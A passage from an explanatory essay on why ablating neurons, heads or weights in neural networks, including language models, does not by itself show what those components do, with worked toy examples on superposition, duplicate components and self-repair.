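4. So the behaviour after the removal shows what the remaining parts do without the missing one.
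5. The difference between the behaviour before and after depends on the missing part and also on all the others. The same resistor might cause a howl when removed from one radio and silence when removed from another.
6. So nobody can work out the part's function from that difference alone. They also need to know something about how the rest of the machine works.

Step 3 denies premise 3, that the rest of the network carries on as before, but the conclusion doesn't depend on step 3. Even if every remaining part followed the same rules as before, the difference would still depend on what those rules were.

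Removing a part from a radio can make it howl, which is a new behaviour, whereas ablation studies usually report the loss of an old one. In both cases, the effect of removing a part does not establish what the part does. Removing the fuse silences a radio, for example, but the fuse does not produce the sound. Losses may seem safer to interpret because "sound producer" is a more natural description of a part than "howl suppressor".

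Gregory objects only to naming a part's function after the symptom its removal causes, without having anything like a circuit diagram. The radio does howl because the part is missing, so the removal is good evidence that the part matters. An engineer with the diagram could explain exactly why the radio howls without it. Gregory also says in the interview that the old idea of vision in one place and memory in another is, "very, very broadly", correct, so he doesn't deny that functions have locations in the brain.

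### Four reasons a network might need a component

Here is an invented example in which four components all matter for addition, and only one of them adds. Part of a network reads two digits, a and b, and produces

output = r × s × (a + b)

One component supplies the digit a, and another computes the sum a + b. A third supplies s, which is 1 when the text contains an addition problem and 0 otherwise. The last supplies r, which is 1 on every input and keeps the output at a size that later layers can use.

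The table shows the output for 5 + 6 after an experimenter sets one component's activation to zero, replaces it with its value from a run on 3 + 4, or replaces it with its value from a run on text without digits, where a and the sum are both 0.

| Component changed | Its role | Set to zero | Copied from 3 + 4 | Copied from text without digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | supplies an input | 6 | 9 | 6 |
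| a + b | computes the answer | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| s | signals the context | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| r | keeps the output in range | 0 | 11 | 11 |

Setting any of them to zero gives a wrong answer. If the rest of the network uses none of these components, every other task will be unaffected, so the loss will be perfectly selective in all four cases. Three of the four rows are identical in that column.

The other columns distinguish them. Copying the sum from 3 + 4 makes the network output 7, the answer to that problem. Copying only the digit makes it output 3 + 6 = 9, which answers neither problem. Copying s or r from another addition problem changes nothing, because neither depends on the problem's digits. Unlike s, r has the same value for every text, so copying it from text without digits also changes nothing.

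Each role also has an example in real networks, though these are messier. Two of the roles occur in a circuit that Wang and colleagues (2022) traced in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 144 attention heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary". Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. S-inhibition heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes the name mover heads pay less attention to "John". The name movers attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output.

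The model needs the S-inhibition heads to choose the right name, but they supply an input and don't write a name to the output. The name movers write the name, so if any heads produce the answer, these do. Ablating the name movers does less damage than one would expect, because backup heads partly take over. But earlier heads have largely determined which name it will be before the name movers act, so "computes the choice of name" describes the whole chain better than any single head.

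### Neurons for French and German

The clearest examples of context signals are single neurons that respond to text in one language. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for such neurons in seven small open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained simple classifiers to predict a property of the text from one or a few neurons. For several properties, such as being in French or being code in the programming language Go, a single neuron was enough to predict it very well.

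They then set the neuron to zero at every token and measured the loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. In the smallest model, ablating one neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% on average and hardly changed the loss in other contexts. In the largest model, which has about 524,000 neurons compared with 12,000 in the smallest, ablating one neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%.

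Removing this single neuron selectively impairs the small model's French, but the 8% increase in loss is too small to show that the model keeps its French in that neuron. If, for example, the loss on French rose from 3 to 3.24, the model's typical probability for the right token (its geometric mean) would fall from about 5% to about 4%. A model that knew no French and guessed evenly among 50,000 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8, so most of the model's French vocabulary and grammar must survive without the neuron.

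The small effect on other languages is also less informative than it looks. The French neuron is nearly inactive on most non-French text, so setting it to zero there changes almost nothing. Anyone who had recorded the neuron's activations could have predicted this without ablating anything.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that neurons like this one help later layers distinguish different uses of the same token. For example, many programming languages have the keyword "return", and one neuron in the 1-billion-parameter model is active on that token only when the code is in Go. A French neuron could do the same for a token that occurs in both French and English.

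In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) studied a neuron in layer 3 of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model that separates German from English text with an F1 score of 0.97, where 1 is perfect. When they fixed the neuron at its average activation on English text, the model's loss on German text rose by more than 10%.

It is even less surprising if English is spared when the neuron is fixed at its English average, because the neuron is already near that value on English text. On German text, the ablation removes the neuron's usual signal and also gives later layers the value that normally accompanies English. In the invented example, this is like copying s from text without digits.

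Quirke and colleagues found that the German neuron directly raises the probabilities of common German tokens and hardly changes those of common English ones. It also affects the output indirectly, through neurons in later layers that respond to the beginnings of particular German sequences and raise the probability of the right continuation. These later neurons become active only if the German neuron is active too. On 189 three-token sequences that depend on this indirect route, fixing the German neuron's activation more than doubled the loss.

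Ablating the German neuron makes the model much worse at completing these sequences, even though other neurons complete them. An experimenter who tested only these sequences would find a large selective loss and could easily conclude that the German neuron completes them.

Copies of Pythia saved throughout training, called checkpoints, make this even clearer. The model learned almost all of the 189 sequences around checkpoint 10, along with most of its general abilities in both languages. The German neuron appeared at about the same time, but until about checkpoint 30, the model could complete the sequences almost as well with the neuron's activation held fixed. It then gradually came to depend on the neuron, while its performance on the sequences barely improved. On German text in general, the damage from ablating the neuron rose from 0.4% at checkpoint 20 to more than 10% at checkpoint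 100.

At the early checkpoints, the network had the German neuron but could perform the task without it. Later in training, the neurons that could already complete the sequences came to require a signal that the text was German, so the task came to depend on the German neuron. If ablation revealed which component performs a task, we would have to conclude, wrongly, that the task had moved into that neuron.

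Quirke and colleagues call it a mystery why the model learns this dependence, since it doesn't seem to improve performance on the sequences. They speculate that the dependence reduces interference from superposition. Unrelated English text might also weakly activate a neuron that detects a German sequence, and requiring the German signal would prevent this. If that's right, part of the benefit is that the network avoids predicting German completions on text that isn't German, which measuring only German loss would miss.

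### Removals that ruin everything

A component can also be necessary because it keeps activations at values that the rest of the network can work with. The most extreme examples are in large language models. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu and colleagues (2024) found that deleting one of the roughly 7 billion weights in Llama-7B destroyed its ability to generate text. Perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, increased by a factor of a hundred to a thousand or more, and accuracy on multiple-choice tests fell to about the level of guessing. Multiplying perplexity by a thousand adds about 6.9 to the loss, a far larger effect than the French neuron's 8%.

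The model needs this one weight to generate text, but the weight does not generate text on its own. Yu and colleagues found that such a "super weight" produces an exceptionally large activation early in the network, which persists through the later layers. When they deleted the weight but restored the activation, the model recovered less than half of its lost accuracy, so the weight must matter in other ways too.

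Sun and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a few activations, at positions such as the first token, can be as much as 100,000 times larger than typical ones and stay nearly constant whatever the text is about. Setting these activations to zero severely impaired the models, but fixing them at their average values made almost no difference. They behave like r in the invented example, which has the same value for every input.

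Normalisation is one reason why later layers might depend on such a constant. Before each block, a transformer divides the activations at a position by a measure of their overall size, in many models the root mean square. If a vector has 4,095 entries of size 1 and one of size 1,000, its root mean square is about 15.7. Setting the large entry to zero reduces the root mean square to about 1, so after normalisation the other entries are nearly 16 times as large as before. They still carry the same information, but the next block receives them at a scale that never occurred in training. Attention heads also direct a large share of their attention to positions with massive activations, and would distribute it very differently without them.

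Researchers can't find super weights by looking for large weights. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirms that super weights are critical in two open models, OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, where the original method of looking for spikes in the activations identifies them. But deleting weights chosen for their large magnitude had no effect in other tests. The paper concludes that the phenomenon depends on each model family's pattern of unusual activations.

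Total collapse is hard to mistake for the loss of one ability, but milder damage can be misleading. If a disturbance to the scale of activations makes every computation slightly less accurate, performance may drop sharply on a demanding test and not at all on an easy one, which will look like a selective loss. Outlier neurons seem to account for at least one apparent "language network" in a language model.

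### Removals that help

Sometimes a network does better at a task without one of its components. In Griffiths and Musolesi's experiments, the larger models answered questions about agents better after their agent neurons were ablated. The circuit in GPT-2 Small contains another case, which researchers have explained.

In the sentence about Mary and John, Wang and colleagues found two heads, which they called negative name movers, that lower the probability of the right answer, "Mary". When they replaced what these heads contribute directly to the output, the model favoured "Mary" more strongly. From this task alone, the heads' function seems to be to make the model worse at names or perhaps, as Wang and colleagues suggested, to keep it from being too confident.

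McDougall and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied what one of these heads does across ordinary text. If earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared, the head finds the earlier occurrence and lowers the token's probability. After "All's fair in love and", for example, the model has some tendency to repeat "love". The head counteracts this tendency, which helps the model predict "war". They estimated that this mechanism accounts for about 77% of the head's effect. The mechanism also improves the model's calibration, bringing its confidence closer to how often it is right.

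In the task with Mary and John, repeating an earlier word happens to be correct. The head lowers the probability of "Mary" for the same reason that it lowers the probability of "love", and has no special connection with names or mistakes. This case is very similar to Gregory's radio. Like the radio's howl, an improvement on one task after ablation depends on what the other components are doing, and here they were promoting a repeated word that was correct.

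### How to tell the roles apart

People who use ablation can accept all of this and still consider ablation one of their best tools. Kadem and Zheng (2026) argue for its use on attention heads in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*. Researchers once treated a head's attention weights as an explanation of the model's decision, since the weights show which words the head attends to. But very different attention patterns can produce the same predictions, and the heads with the strongest attention aren't always the ones that matter. Ablating a head at least alters the model and shows whether the model's behaviour changes.

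I would put the case more weakly than Kadem and Zheng do when they speak of ablation as establishing which heads "drive" behaviour.

Ablating either the German neuron or the neurons that complete German sequences would change the behaviour, even though they have different functions. Distinguishing those functions takes a combination of several tasks, graded interventions and a traced pathway.

Testing several tasks narrows down what the neuron signals. If it stored one piece of German, such as verb endings, ablating it should mainly damage performance on that piece. A signal that the text is German should matter in many places, especially where a token is ambiguous, such as "die", which is an article in German and a verb in English.

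In a graded intervention, the experimenter moves the neuron's activation in small steps from its English average to its German average, instead of only switching it off. On German text, setting the activation to one fixed value near the German average should restore most of the lost performance, whatever the sentence is about, just as s = 1 works for every addition problem. No fixed value could do this for a neuron that encoded which word comes next. On English text, raising the activation should make German continuations more likely.

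Quirke and colleagues traced the pathway by separating the neuron's direct effect on the output from its indirect effect through later layers:

1. They ran the model normally and saved the activations of all the later layers.
2. They ran it again with the German neuron fixed at its English average, but put the saved activations back into the later layers. Any remaining damage had to come from the neuron's direct effect.
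3. For the indirect effect, they did the reverse. They saved the later activations from a run with the neuron fixed, then put those into a run where the neuron was working normally.

The damage came through the later layers on the 189 sequences, but both routes mattered on German text in general. The neuron therefore has two of the four roles. It signals the context to later neurons and computes a small part of the answer itself by raising the probabilities of common German tokens.

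This supports both sides. Ablation helped find the pathway, because Quirke and colleagues discovered the sequences by searching for text where holding the neuron's activation fixed did a lot of indirect damage. But they could say what the neuron was doing only after learning what the later neurons did with its signal, and Gregory had said that such knowledge of the rest of the machine was necessary. Because they chose sequences on which the neuron mattered, they make no claim about how many other German sequences depend on it.

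Even labels like "German neuron" and "French neuron" are provisional. Gurnee and colleagues found that their French neuron also responds to French names in text that isn't French. They point out that it might respond to other features too rare to appear in a random sample of text. Average loss over French and a few other contexts would be unlikely to reveal the effect of removing those features.

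## Removing a neuron that carries several features

Premise 4 is that the removed part is a proper unit, meaning that everything it carries belongs to one function. A neuron that carries several features breaks this premise. Deleting it damages all of those features, but often some much more than others, which can look exactly like the loss of a dedicated part. It is also possible to miss a function that is separable from everything else the network does, because no neuron belongs to that function alone.

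### Why features share neurons

Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in small networks. Their basic model compresses a list of feature values x into a shorter list of hidden values, h = Wx, and reconstructs x as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Each column of W is the direction for one feature, and the model reconstructs that feature from the dot product of h with the same direction. In the training data, each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1.

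When S was low, so that most features were present most of the time, the model stored only the most important features, in perpendicular directions. As the features became sparser, it began to store more of them, at first by giving pairs of features opposite directions. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions, however sparse the features were.

Whether a network does better by sharing a neuron between features depends on how often those features are present. Suppose one hidden neuron has to represent two equally important features, each present with probability p. The network could store only the first and always guess the average value of the second, which gives an expected squared error of p/3 − p²/4. Or it could set h = x₁ − x₂ and read the first feature from positive values and the second from negative ones. This produces errors only when both features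 are present, and the expected error is p²/3. At p = 0.1, the expected error is 0.031 if the network ignores the second feature and 0.003 if the two share the neuron. If both features are always present, the errors are 0.083 and 0.333. Elhage and colleagues found that trained models switch abruptly between strategies like these as sparsity and importance change.

### Three features in two neurons

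With three equally important and equally sparse features in two dimensions, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle. Suppose the three directions are at 0, 120 and 240 degrees:

- feature 1 = (1, 0)
- feature 2 = (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature 3 = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first number is the feature's weight on neuron 1, and the second is its weight on neuron 2. Both neurons are linear, so each neuron's activation is a weighted sum of the features. Neuron 1 carries information about all three features.

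If only feature 1 is present, at full strength, its readout is 1 and the other two readouts are −0.5, which a ReLU would turn into 0. The same holds for the other features by symmetry. If we delete neuron 1 by setting it to zero, feature 2 produces the activation (0, 0.87), whose dot product with feature 2's direction is 0.87² = 0.75. The table gives each feature's readout when that feature is the only one present.

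| Feature | Intact | Neuron 1 deleted | Neuron 2 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Suppose the network counts a feature as detected when its readout is above 0.5. Deleting neuron 1 then stops the network from detecting feature 1 but not feature 2, and deleting neuron 2 does the reverse. Neuron 1 serves all three features, and neuron 2 serves features 2 and 3 equally, yet this perfect double dissociation suggests that neuron 1 is for feature 1 and neuron 2 is for feature 2.

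Recording the readouts themselves, instead of only whether they pass the threshold, would show that deleting neuron 1 reduces feature 2's strength by a quarter. The crossed pattern would remain, though, because feature 2 would still be stronger than feature 1 after neuron 1 is deleted, and the reverse would hold after neuron 2 is deleted.

There is a simple rule behind these numbers. Let v be a feature's direction, with length 1, and let e be the axis of the deleted neuron. Deletion leaves v − (v·e)e, and the dot product of this with v is 1 − (v·e)². Since v·e is the cosine of the angle θ between the feature and the axis,

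surviving share = 1 − cos²θ

Squaring the weights exaggerates differences between features. Deleting a neuron removes 81% of the readout of a feature with a weight of 0.9 on it, but only 9% for a feature with a weight of 0.3. In their absolute-value networks, Elhage and colleagues saw many neurons with one large weight and a few smaller ones, and deleting such a neuron would produce a convincing selective loss. For a feature spread evenly over 100 neurons, cos²θ is 0.01 for each neuron, so deleting any one of them removes only 1% of the feature's readout. Experiments that delete one neuron at a time will therefore tend to find the features that happen to lie near a neuron's axis.

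Rotating all three features by 45 degrees changes the results of the deletions but leaves the intact network's behaviour the same on every input. This is because the intact network's readouts depend only on the angles between features.

| Feature | Angle | Neuron 1 deleted | Neuron 2 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45° | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 165° | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 285° | 0.93 | 0.07 |

Features 2 and 3 now dissociate, and deleting either neuron halves feature 1. Two experimenters, each with one of these networks, would divide the same three features between the neurons differently, even though the networks differ only in the triangle's orientation relative to the axes.

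Every orientation gives a double dissociation between some pair of features. After neuron 1 is deleted, the surviving shares of the three features always average 0.5 but can't all equal 0.5, so at least one is above 0.5 and at least one is below. Each feature's surviving shares after the two deletions add up to 1, so deleting neuron 2 instead leaves the first of these features below 0.5 and the second above. A double dissociation in this network is therefore no evidence of a dedicated neuron, because an experimenter who tests all three features is certain to find one.

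The result also depends on the inputs. In the original orientation, if features 1 and 2 are both present, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and interference reduces both readouts to 0.5. Deleting neuron 1 raises feature 2's readout to 0.75. An experimenter who tested only inputs with both features would conclude that neuron 1 was suppressing feature 2.

### Circuits with no neurons of their own

The triangle stores features but doesn't compute anything with them. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with 40 hidden neurons to output the absolute value of each of 100 features. Without superposition, this takes 200 neurons, two per feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). When the features were sparse enough, the networks approximated the absolute values of more features than they had neurons.

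Several theorists have since asked how much computation can fit into a network this way. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, showed that a network of width d can emulate a sparse circuit of logic gates with a width of about d^1.5. Bushnaq and Mendel (2024), in *Circuits in Superposition*, extended the idea from logic gates to whole small networks. Their post now has a notice that some of the mathematics was wrong, because errors grow too fast from layer to layer. *Circuits in Superposition 2* gives a corrected construction:

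1. Take T independent small networks, or circuits, each with d neurons per layer, and one large network with D neurons per layer. D is less than Td, so the circuits can't all have neurons of their own.
2. Assign each circuit neuron to S neurons of the large network, so that any two circuit neurons have at most one large-network neuron in common.
3. To read a circuit neuron's value, average over its S copies. If another circuit disturbs one copy, the average moves by only 1/S of the disturbance.
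4. Build each weight matrix of the large network as a sum with one term per circuit, W = Σ EₜwₜUₜ. Here Uₜ reads circuit t's values from the large network, wₜ is the circuit's own weight matrix, and Eₜ writes the results back.
5. Reshuffle the assignments at every layer, so that the same circuits don't keep disturbing one another.

This works only if few circuits (at most z) are active on any input. An active circuit leaks some of its signal into inactive circuits that share its neurons. The inactive circuits' weights are still in the sum, so part of the leak returns to the active circuits as noise in the next layer. The ReLU limits this noise, because a neuron with no active circuits receives an input at or below zero and outputs zero. The remaining error is typically about √(zTd²/D²) from the second layer onwards, and it grows with the square root of the number of further layers.

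Keeping the worst errors small limits T, the number of circuits that fit, to roughly D²/(z²d²), ignoring logarithmic factors. With dedicated neurons, the limit would be D/d. T therefore grows with the square of the width D, and so with the number of weights rather than the number of neurons. Bushnaq and Mendel had already reached that conclusion, and it still holds after the correction.

For example, let D = 10,000, d = 4, z = 2 and S = 5. If each neuron served only one circuit, the large network would have room for 2,500 circuits. If it holds 20,000 circuits instead, the typical error is √(2 × 20,000 × 16 / 100,000,000), or about 0.08, and each of its neurons carries parts of 40 circuits.

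Now consider three ways of removing something from one layer of this network:

- **Deleting one neuron** takes away one of the five copies of a neuron in each of 40 circuits. The other 19,960 circuits lose nothing.
- **Deleting all 20 neurons that carry one circuit** destroys that circuit, but it also takes a fifth of the signal from about 200 others.
- **Subtracting EₜwₜUₜ from the weights** removes circuit t's computation in that layer and leaves the other circuits as they were, with slightly less noise.

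The circuits are separable, because one can remove any of them without altering what the others compute. But deleting whole neurons cannot do this cleanly. Choosing better axes wouldn't fully solve the problem either. Learned rotations like those Saha and colleagues used can recover functions that have their own perpendicular subspaces, but 20,000 four-dimensional subspaces cannot all be perpendicular in 10,000 dimensions.

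These constructions are possible, but it is less clear that training produces anything like them. Bushnaq and Mendel say that real networks probably don't work exactly this way. *Rotations in Superposition* tested the corrected framework with hand-coded weights and found that it worked when T(d/D)² was below about 0.004. The example above just meets this condition, but a network that meets it and is small enough to run on a laptop has little room for superposition.

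*Circuits in Superposition 2* also tentatively predicts that circuits in real networks each use only a small share of the neurons, since any neuron that passes on a circuit's signal also passes on noise. If so, ablating a small group of neurons would be enough to disable a circuit. *Compressed Computation* (2025) notes that the theoretical constructions generally rely on sparse weights to limit interference, but its own toy model has dense circuits, so the prediction is still open.

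### Testing two roles out of ten

A neuron that contributes to ten abilities can easily look specific to one if an experimenter tests only two. Suppose the model has 100 abilities, and the experimenter finds one of the neuron's ten, then chooses a control task at random from the other 99. The probability that the neuron has no role in the control is 90/99, or 91%. With five controls, the probability that it has no role in any of them is still 61%, and with 20 it is 12%.

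Choosing controls that resemble the target task may make a neuron's other roles harder to detect. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, features that tended to occur together got nearly perpendicular directions when there was room, while features that never occurred together were more likely to interfere. If language models do something similar, a neuron's other roles will often involve text quite unlike the text in which the experimenter found the first one, and a narrow set of test sentences could show no sign of superposition.

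In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues searched the Pythia models for neurons that respond to 21 compound expressions, such as "social security" and "prime factors". They compared phrases containing each expression with phrases containing only one of its two words. For every expression, they found many individual neurons that distinguished the two kinds of phrase almost perfectly.

On a wider sample of text, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. One of the "prime factors" neurons also responded to the beginning of "International Covenant". Across ten billion tokens, 16 of this neuron's 20 strongest responses were to German words starting with "Schönhe". An ablation test that used only the original phrases could have found a selective loss and missed the effects on these other phrases.

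A model can recognise an expression using neurons that aren't specific to it. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons that each respond to "social security" and to many other things, which mostly differ from neuron to neuron. The sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other observed combination of tokens, so this feature is available to later layers.

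They also looked at the weights for signs of superposition and concluded that the first quarter of the layers has much more of it than the rest. Experimenters should therefore be especially reluctant to assign a single function to a neuron in an early layer.

### Two features or one word?

A neuron's features can be hard to count. A neuron that responds to "bank" in sentences about loans and in sentences about rivers may carry two unrelated features, or only one, for the word "bank".

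Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy*, tested how common this is by comparing the neurons that were active for the same word with different meanings and for different words with the same meaning. Across nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, sharing a word produced more overlap in active neurons than sharing a meaning. They warn that standard measures count some of this overlap as superposition when the neurons may just be representing the word.

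Ait Hou and Hwa then ran an ablation experiment on GPT-2 with 53 words that each have two senses, A and B. They called a neuron sense-selective if its mean activations for the two senses differed by more than two standard deviations, and sense-blind if they differed by less than half a standard deviation and the neuron was reasonably active. They replaced the activations of 142 neurons at the target word with their averages and measured the change in perplexity on sentences using each sense, where a positive change means the model got worse.

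| Neurons ablated | Sense A sentences | Sense B sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

The first two rows show a double dissociation between two meanings of the same word. Ablating sense-blind neurons hardly affected the model's handling of either meaning, so it didn't separate them. If those neurons were compressing two separate concepts, one would expect removing them to do more damage.

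However, the effect on sense A is weak. Ablating the neurons selective for that sense changed perplexity on sense A sentences by 0.55, while ablating random neurons changed it by 0.64 in the opposite direction. Ait Hou and Hwa report that sense-selective ablation was 6.6 times as specific as sense-blind ablation, where specificity is the absolute difference between the effects on the two senses. That figure averages both selective groups, and most of it comes from sense B. For sense A alone, the ratio is under 3. Random ablation was also more specific than sense-blind ablation, so a modest specificity score is weak evidence that the ablated neurons are selective for a sense.

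Other measures and models show the same pattern, but the effect is weaker in larger models. In GPT-2, ablating selective neurons lowered accuracy at distinguishing senses by 8 percentage points, from 73%, while ablating sense-blind neurons lowered it by less than one point. In models of up to 345 million parameters, ablating selective neurons changed the output distribution three to five times as much as ablating the other groups, but in models with 12 to 13 billion parameters, the ratio was only 1.2 to 2.1.

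Shared words don't explain most polysemantic neurons. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected for them in GPT-2, they reclassified 6.5% of the neurons that a standard measure had flagged as polysemantic in one layer, and an average of 10.4% across all layers. They call this a conservative lower bound. Shared words also couldn't explain a neuron that responds to both "prime factors" and "Schönhe", which have no word in common.

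### Where neurons and features line up

Rotation was harmless in the triangle example because the neurons were linear. When each neuron has its own nonlinearity, the neuron axes matter, and training can favour features that lie along them. This may be why removing a unit in image classifiers hurt its worst-hit class more than removing a random direction did.

Elhage and colleagues saw the same tendency when they added a ReLU to the hidden layer of their toy model. Features began to line up with neurons, and when the features weren't too sparse, many neurons represented exactly one. More neurons became polysemantic as sparsity increased, but both kinds could exist in the same model. In the networks that computed absolute values, neurons for the most important features tended to represent only one feature. Premise 4 can therefore hold for only some of the neurons in a network.

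There is also evidence from larger models. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight language model. They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the choice between singular and plural verbs. When they kept only the top 200 or so neurons and replaced the others with their averages, the model retained nearly all of its preference for the correct verb. When they instead replaced those 200 with their averages and kept the others, the model lost nearly all of that preference.

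Arora and colleagues needed about 100 times as many components when they replaced neurons with the MLP layers' outputs, which have no nonlinearity on each axis. The neurons did as well as features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned set. Many researchers had turned to sparse autoencoders because they assumed that neurons mixed too many features to be useful.

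This shows that the model's preference depends on few neurons, but those neurons may have other functions. Arora and colleagues tested them on short template sentences about agreement. In the packed network described above, each circuit also uses only 20 neurons in a layer, and each of those neurons serves 39 other circuits.

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* comes closer to testing for other roles because it starts from general text rather than a chosen task. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) estimated which neurons mattered most to the predictions of the base version of the same model on ten million prompts. They then grouped neurons that often mattered together and tested the groups on ten million further prompts.

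One group of neurons raises the probability of words that begin with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues tested six of these neurons, each in a different layer, on random prompts ending in "an". Removing all six changed the probability of the model's most likely next word by 0.42 on average, from a mean of 0.57, while removing six random neurons had almost no effect. They then kept these six neurons and four others that are important on a large share of all prompts, and removed the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers. This changed the probability by only 0.08 on average.

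The group's role also seems to be specific. Of the 20,339 new prompts on which the full group was both necessary and sufficient by their criteria, 99.7% ended in "an". This is much better evidence for premise 4 than a comparison with one or two control tasks. But the test covers only the group acting together, so a single member could still contribute to some other prediction on which the group failed the test. The grouping method also puts each neuron in at most one group at any one setting, so it isn't well suited to finding neurons that work in several.

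Shilov and colleagues found thousands of such groups, for jobs that include addition, closing brackets and copying names from earlier in the text. But a group could account for the contribution of at least one layer on only 10.3% of the new prompts, and of twelve or more layers on only 3.3%. They suggest that some of the remaining predictions may depend on computations that small groups of neurons can't capture, and that their search probably missed others.

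## When other parts take over

Premise 3 is that the rest of the network works as it did before a component is removed. Removing a useful component can look harmless for at least three reasons. Another component may have been doing the same job all along. A component that normally contributes little may contribute more after the removal. Later layers may also rescale what is left, which strengthens the remaining signals.

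Premise 3 still holds when a component has duplicates. The rest of the network carries on as before, which is why performance doesn't fall. But unchanged performance doesn't show that the ablated component does nothing.

### Duplicates and joint removal

The table gives accuracy on a task in two invented networks where components X and Y both matter. In one network, either component is enough for the task, and in the other, both are necessary.

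| Components present | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 100% | 100% |
| Y only | 100% | 0% |
| X only | 100% | 0% |
| Neither | 0% | 0% |

If either component X or component Y is enough for a task, removing one leaves performance unchanged, but removing both eliminates it. If both are needed, removing either one eliminates all performance, so the two losses add up to 200% of the original performance. The loss from removing a single component therefore doesn't measure its share of the work.

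Pruning experiments gave early evidence that real networks contain duplicate parts. Kadem and Zheng cite two studies from 2019 in which most attention heads could be removed without a catastrophic loss of performance.

One way to assign shares that add up properly is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides a joint reward among players. For a network, the procedure is:

1. Start with all the components removed.
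2. Restore them one at a time in a random order, and record how much performance rises when X returns.
3. Repeat for other orders and average the rises.

Two components can return in only two orders. If either is enough, X adds 100% when it returns first and nothing when it returns second, so its Shapley value is 50%. If both are needed, X adds nothing when it returns first and 100% when it returns second, so its value is again 50%. The shares now add up to 100% in both networks, but they are identical even though the networks are opposites. Telling the networks apart requires comparing the joint loss with the sum of the single losses. The joint loss is 100% in both, while the single losses add up to 0% if either component is enough and 200% if both are needed.

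In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) applied the method to the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier. Removing the ten filters with the highest values lowered its accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference.

The method takes a lot of computation because n components have 2ⁿ possible subsets, so researchers sample some of the possible orderings of the components. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) studied Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 256 "experts" (blocks, only a few of which it uses for each token). They sampled 1,000 orderings, which took nearly nine days on one high-end graphics processor. In one early layer, removing one expert lowered average accuracy by 16%, while removing the other seven barely lowered it. Dixit and colleagues warn that individual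 values don't reveal whether two units are redundant, and suggest analysing pairs.

Shapley analysis also depends on the assumption that the behaviour of heavily damaged networks is informative about the intact one. X is equally likely to return at any point in the order, so about half of the measurements come from networks with more than half of their other components missing. Ghorbani and Zou found that performance is close to zero when enough filters are missing, and they save time by counting any contribution in such networks as zero. They don't retrain the damaged networks, since that would take far too much computation. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, point out that a full account of one path among k would need its effect in all 2^(k−1) combinations of the others, and that the Shapley value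 is only the mean of these effects.

### Direct and total effects

We need a different comparison to detect a backup that becomes active only after a removal. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The final residual stream is the sum of everything the components have added to it. If we hold the final normalisation fixed, a token's logit is therefore also a sum, with one term for each component.

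The direct effect of an ablation is the change in the output when every other component keeps its original activation. The total effect, which an ordinary ablation measures, is the change in the output when the activations of later components are allowed to change too.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

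Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit, and ΔDE is the change in the ablated component's direct contribution to it. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and the ablation reduces that contribution to 0. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

The number can be positive even when no other component has taken over the job. In each invented case below, a component adds to the right answer's lead over a wrong one, and removing that component lowers the lead by 3.

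| What the other components do | Lead before | Lead after | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A duplicate adds 3 all along | 3 + 3 = 6 | 0 + 3 = 3 | 0 |
| A backup adds 2 only after the removal | 5 + 0 = 5 | 0 + 2 = 2 | 2 |
| An opponent subtracts 2 until the removal | 5 − 2 = 3 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 2 |
| The others add 10, and rescaling multiplies this by 1.2 after the removal | 5 + 10 = 15 | 0 + 12 = 12 | 2 |

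If the ablated component has a duplicate, the model still gets the answer right, even though self-repair is zero. With an opponent, self-repair is 2 only because the opponent has stopped lowering the right answer's score, and that answer no longer scores above the alternative.

Rescaling in the final normalisation multiplies all the logits by the same positive number, so it can make a model more or less confident but can't change which answer has the highest logit. It can therefore hide damage when an experimenter measures logits, but not when they measure accuracy.

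### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

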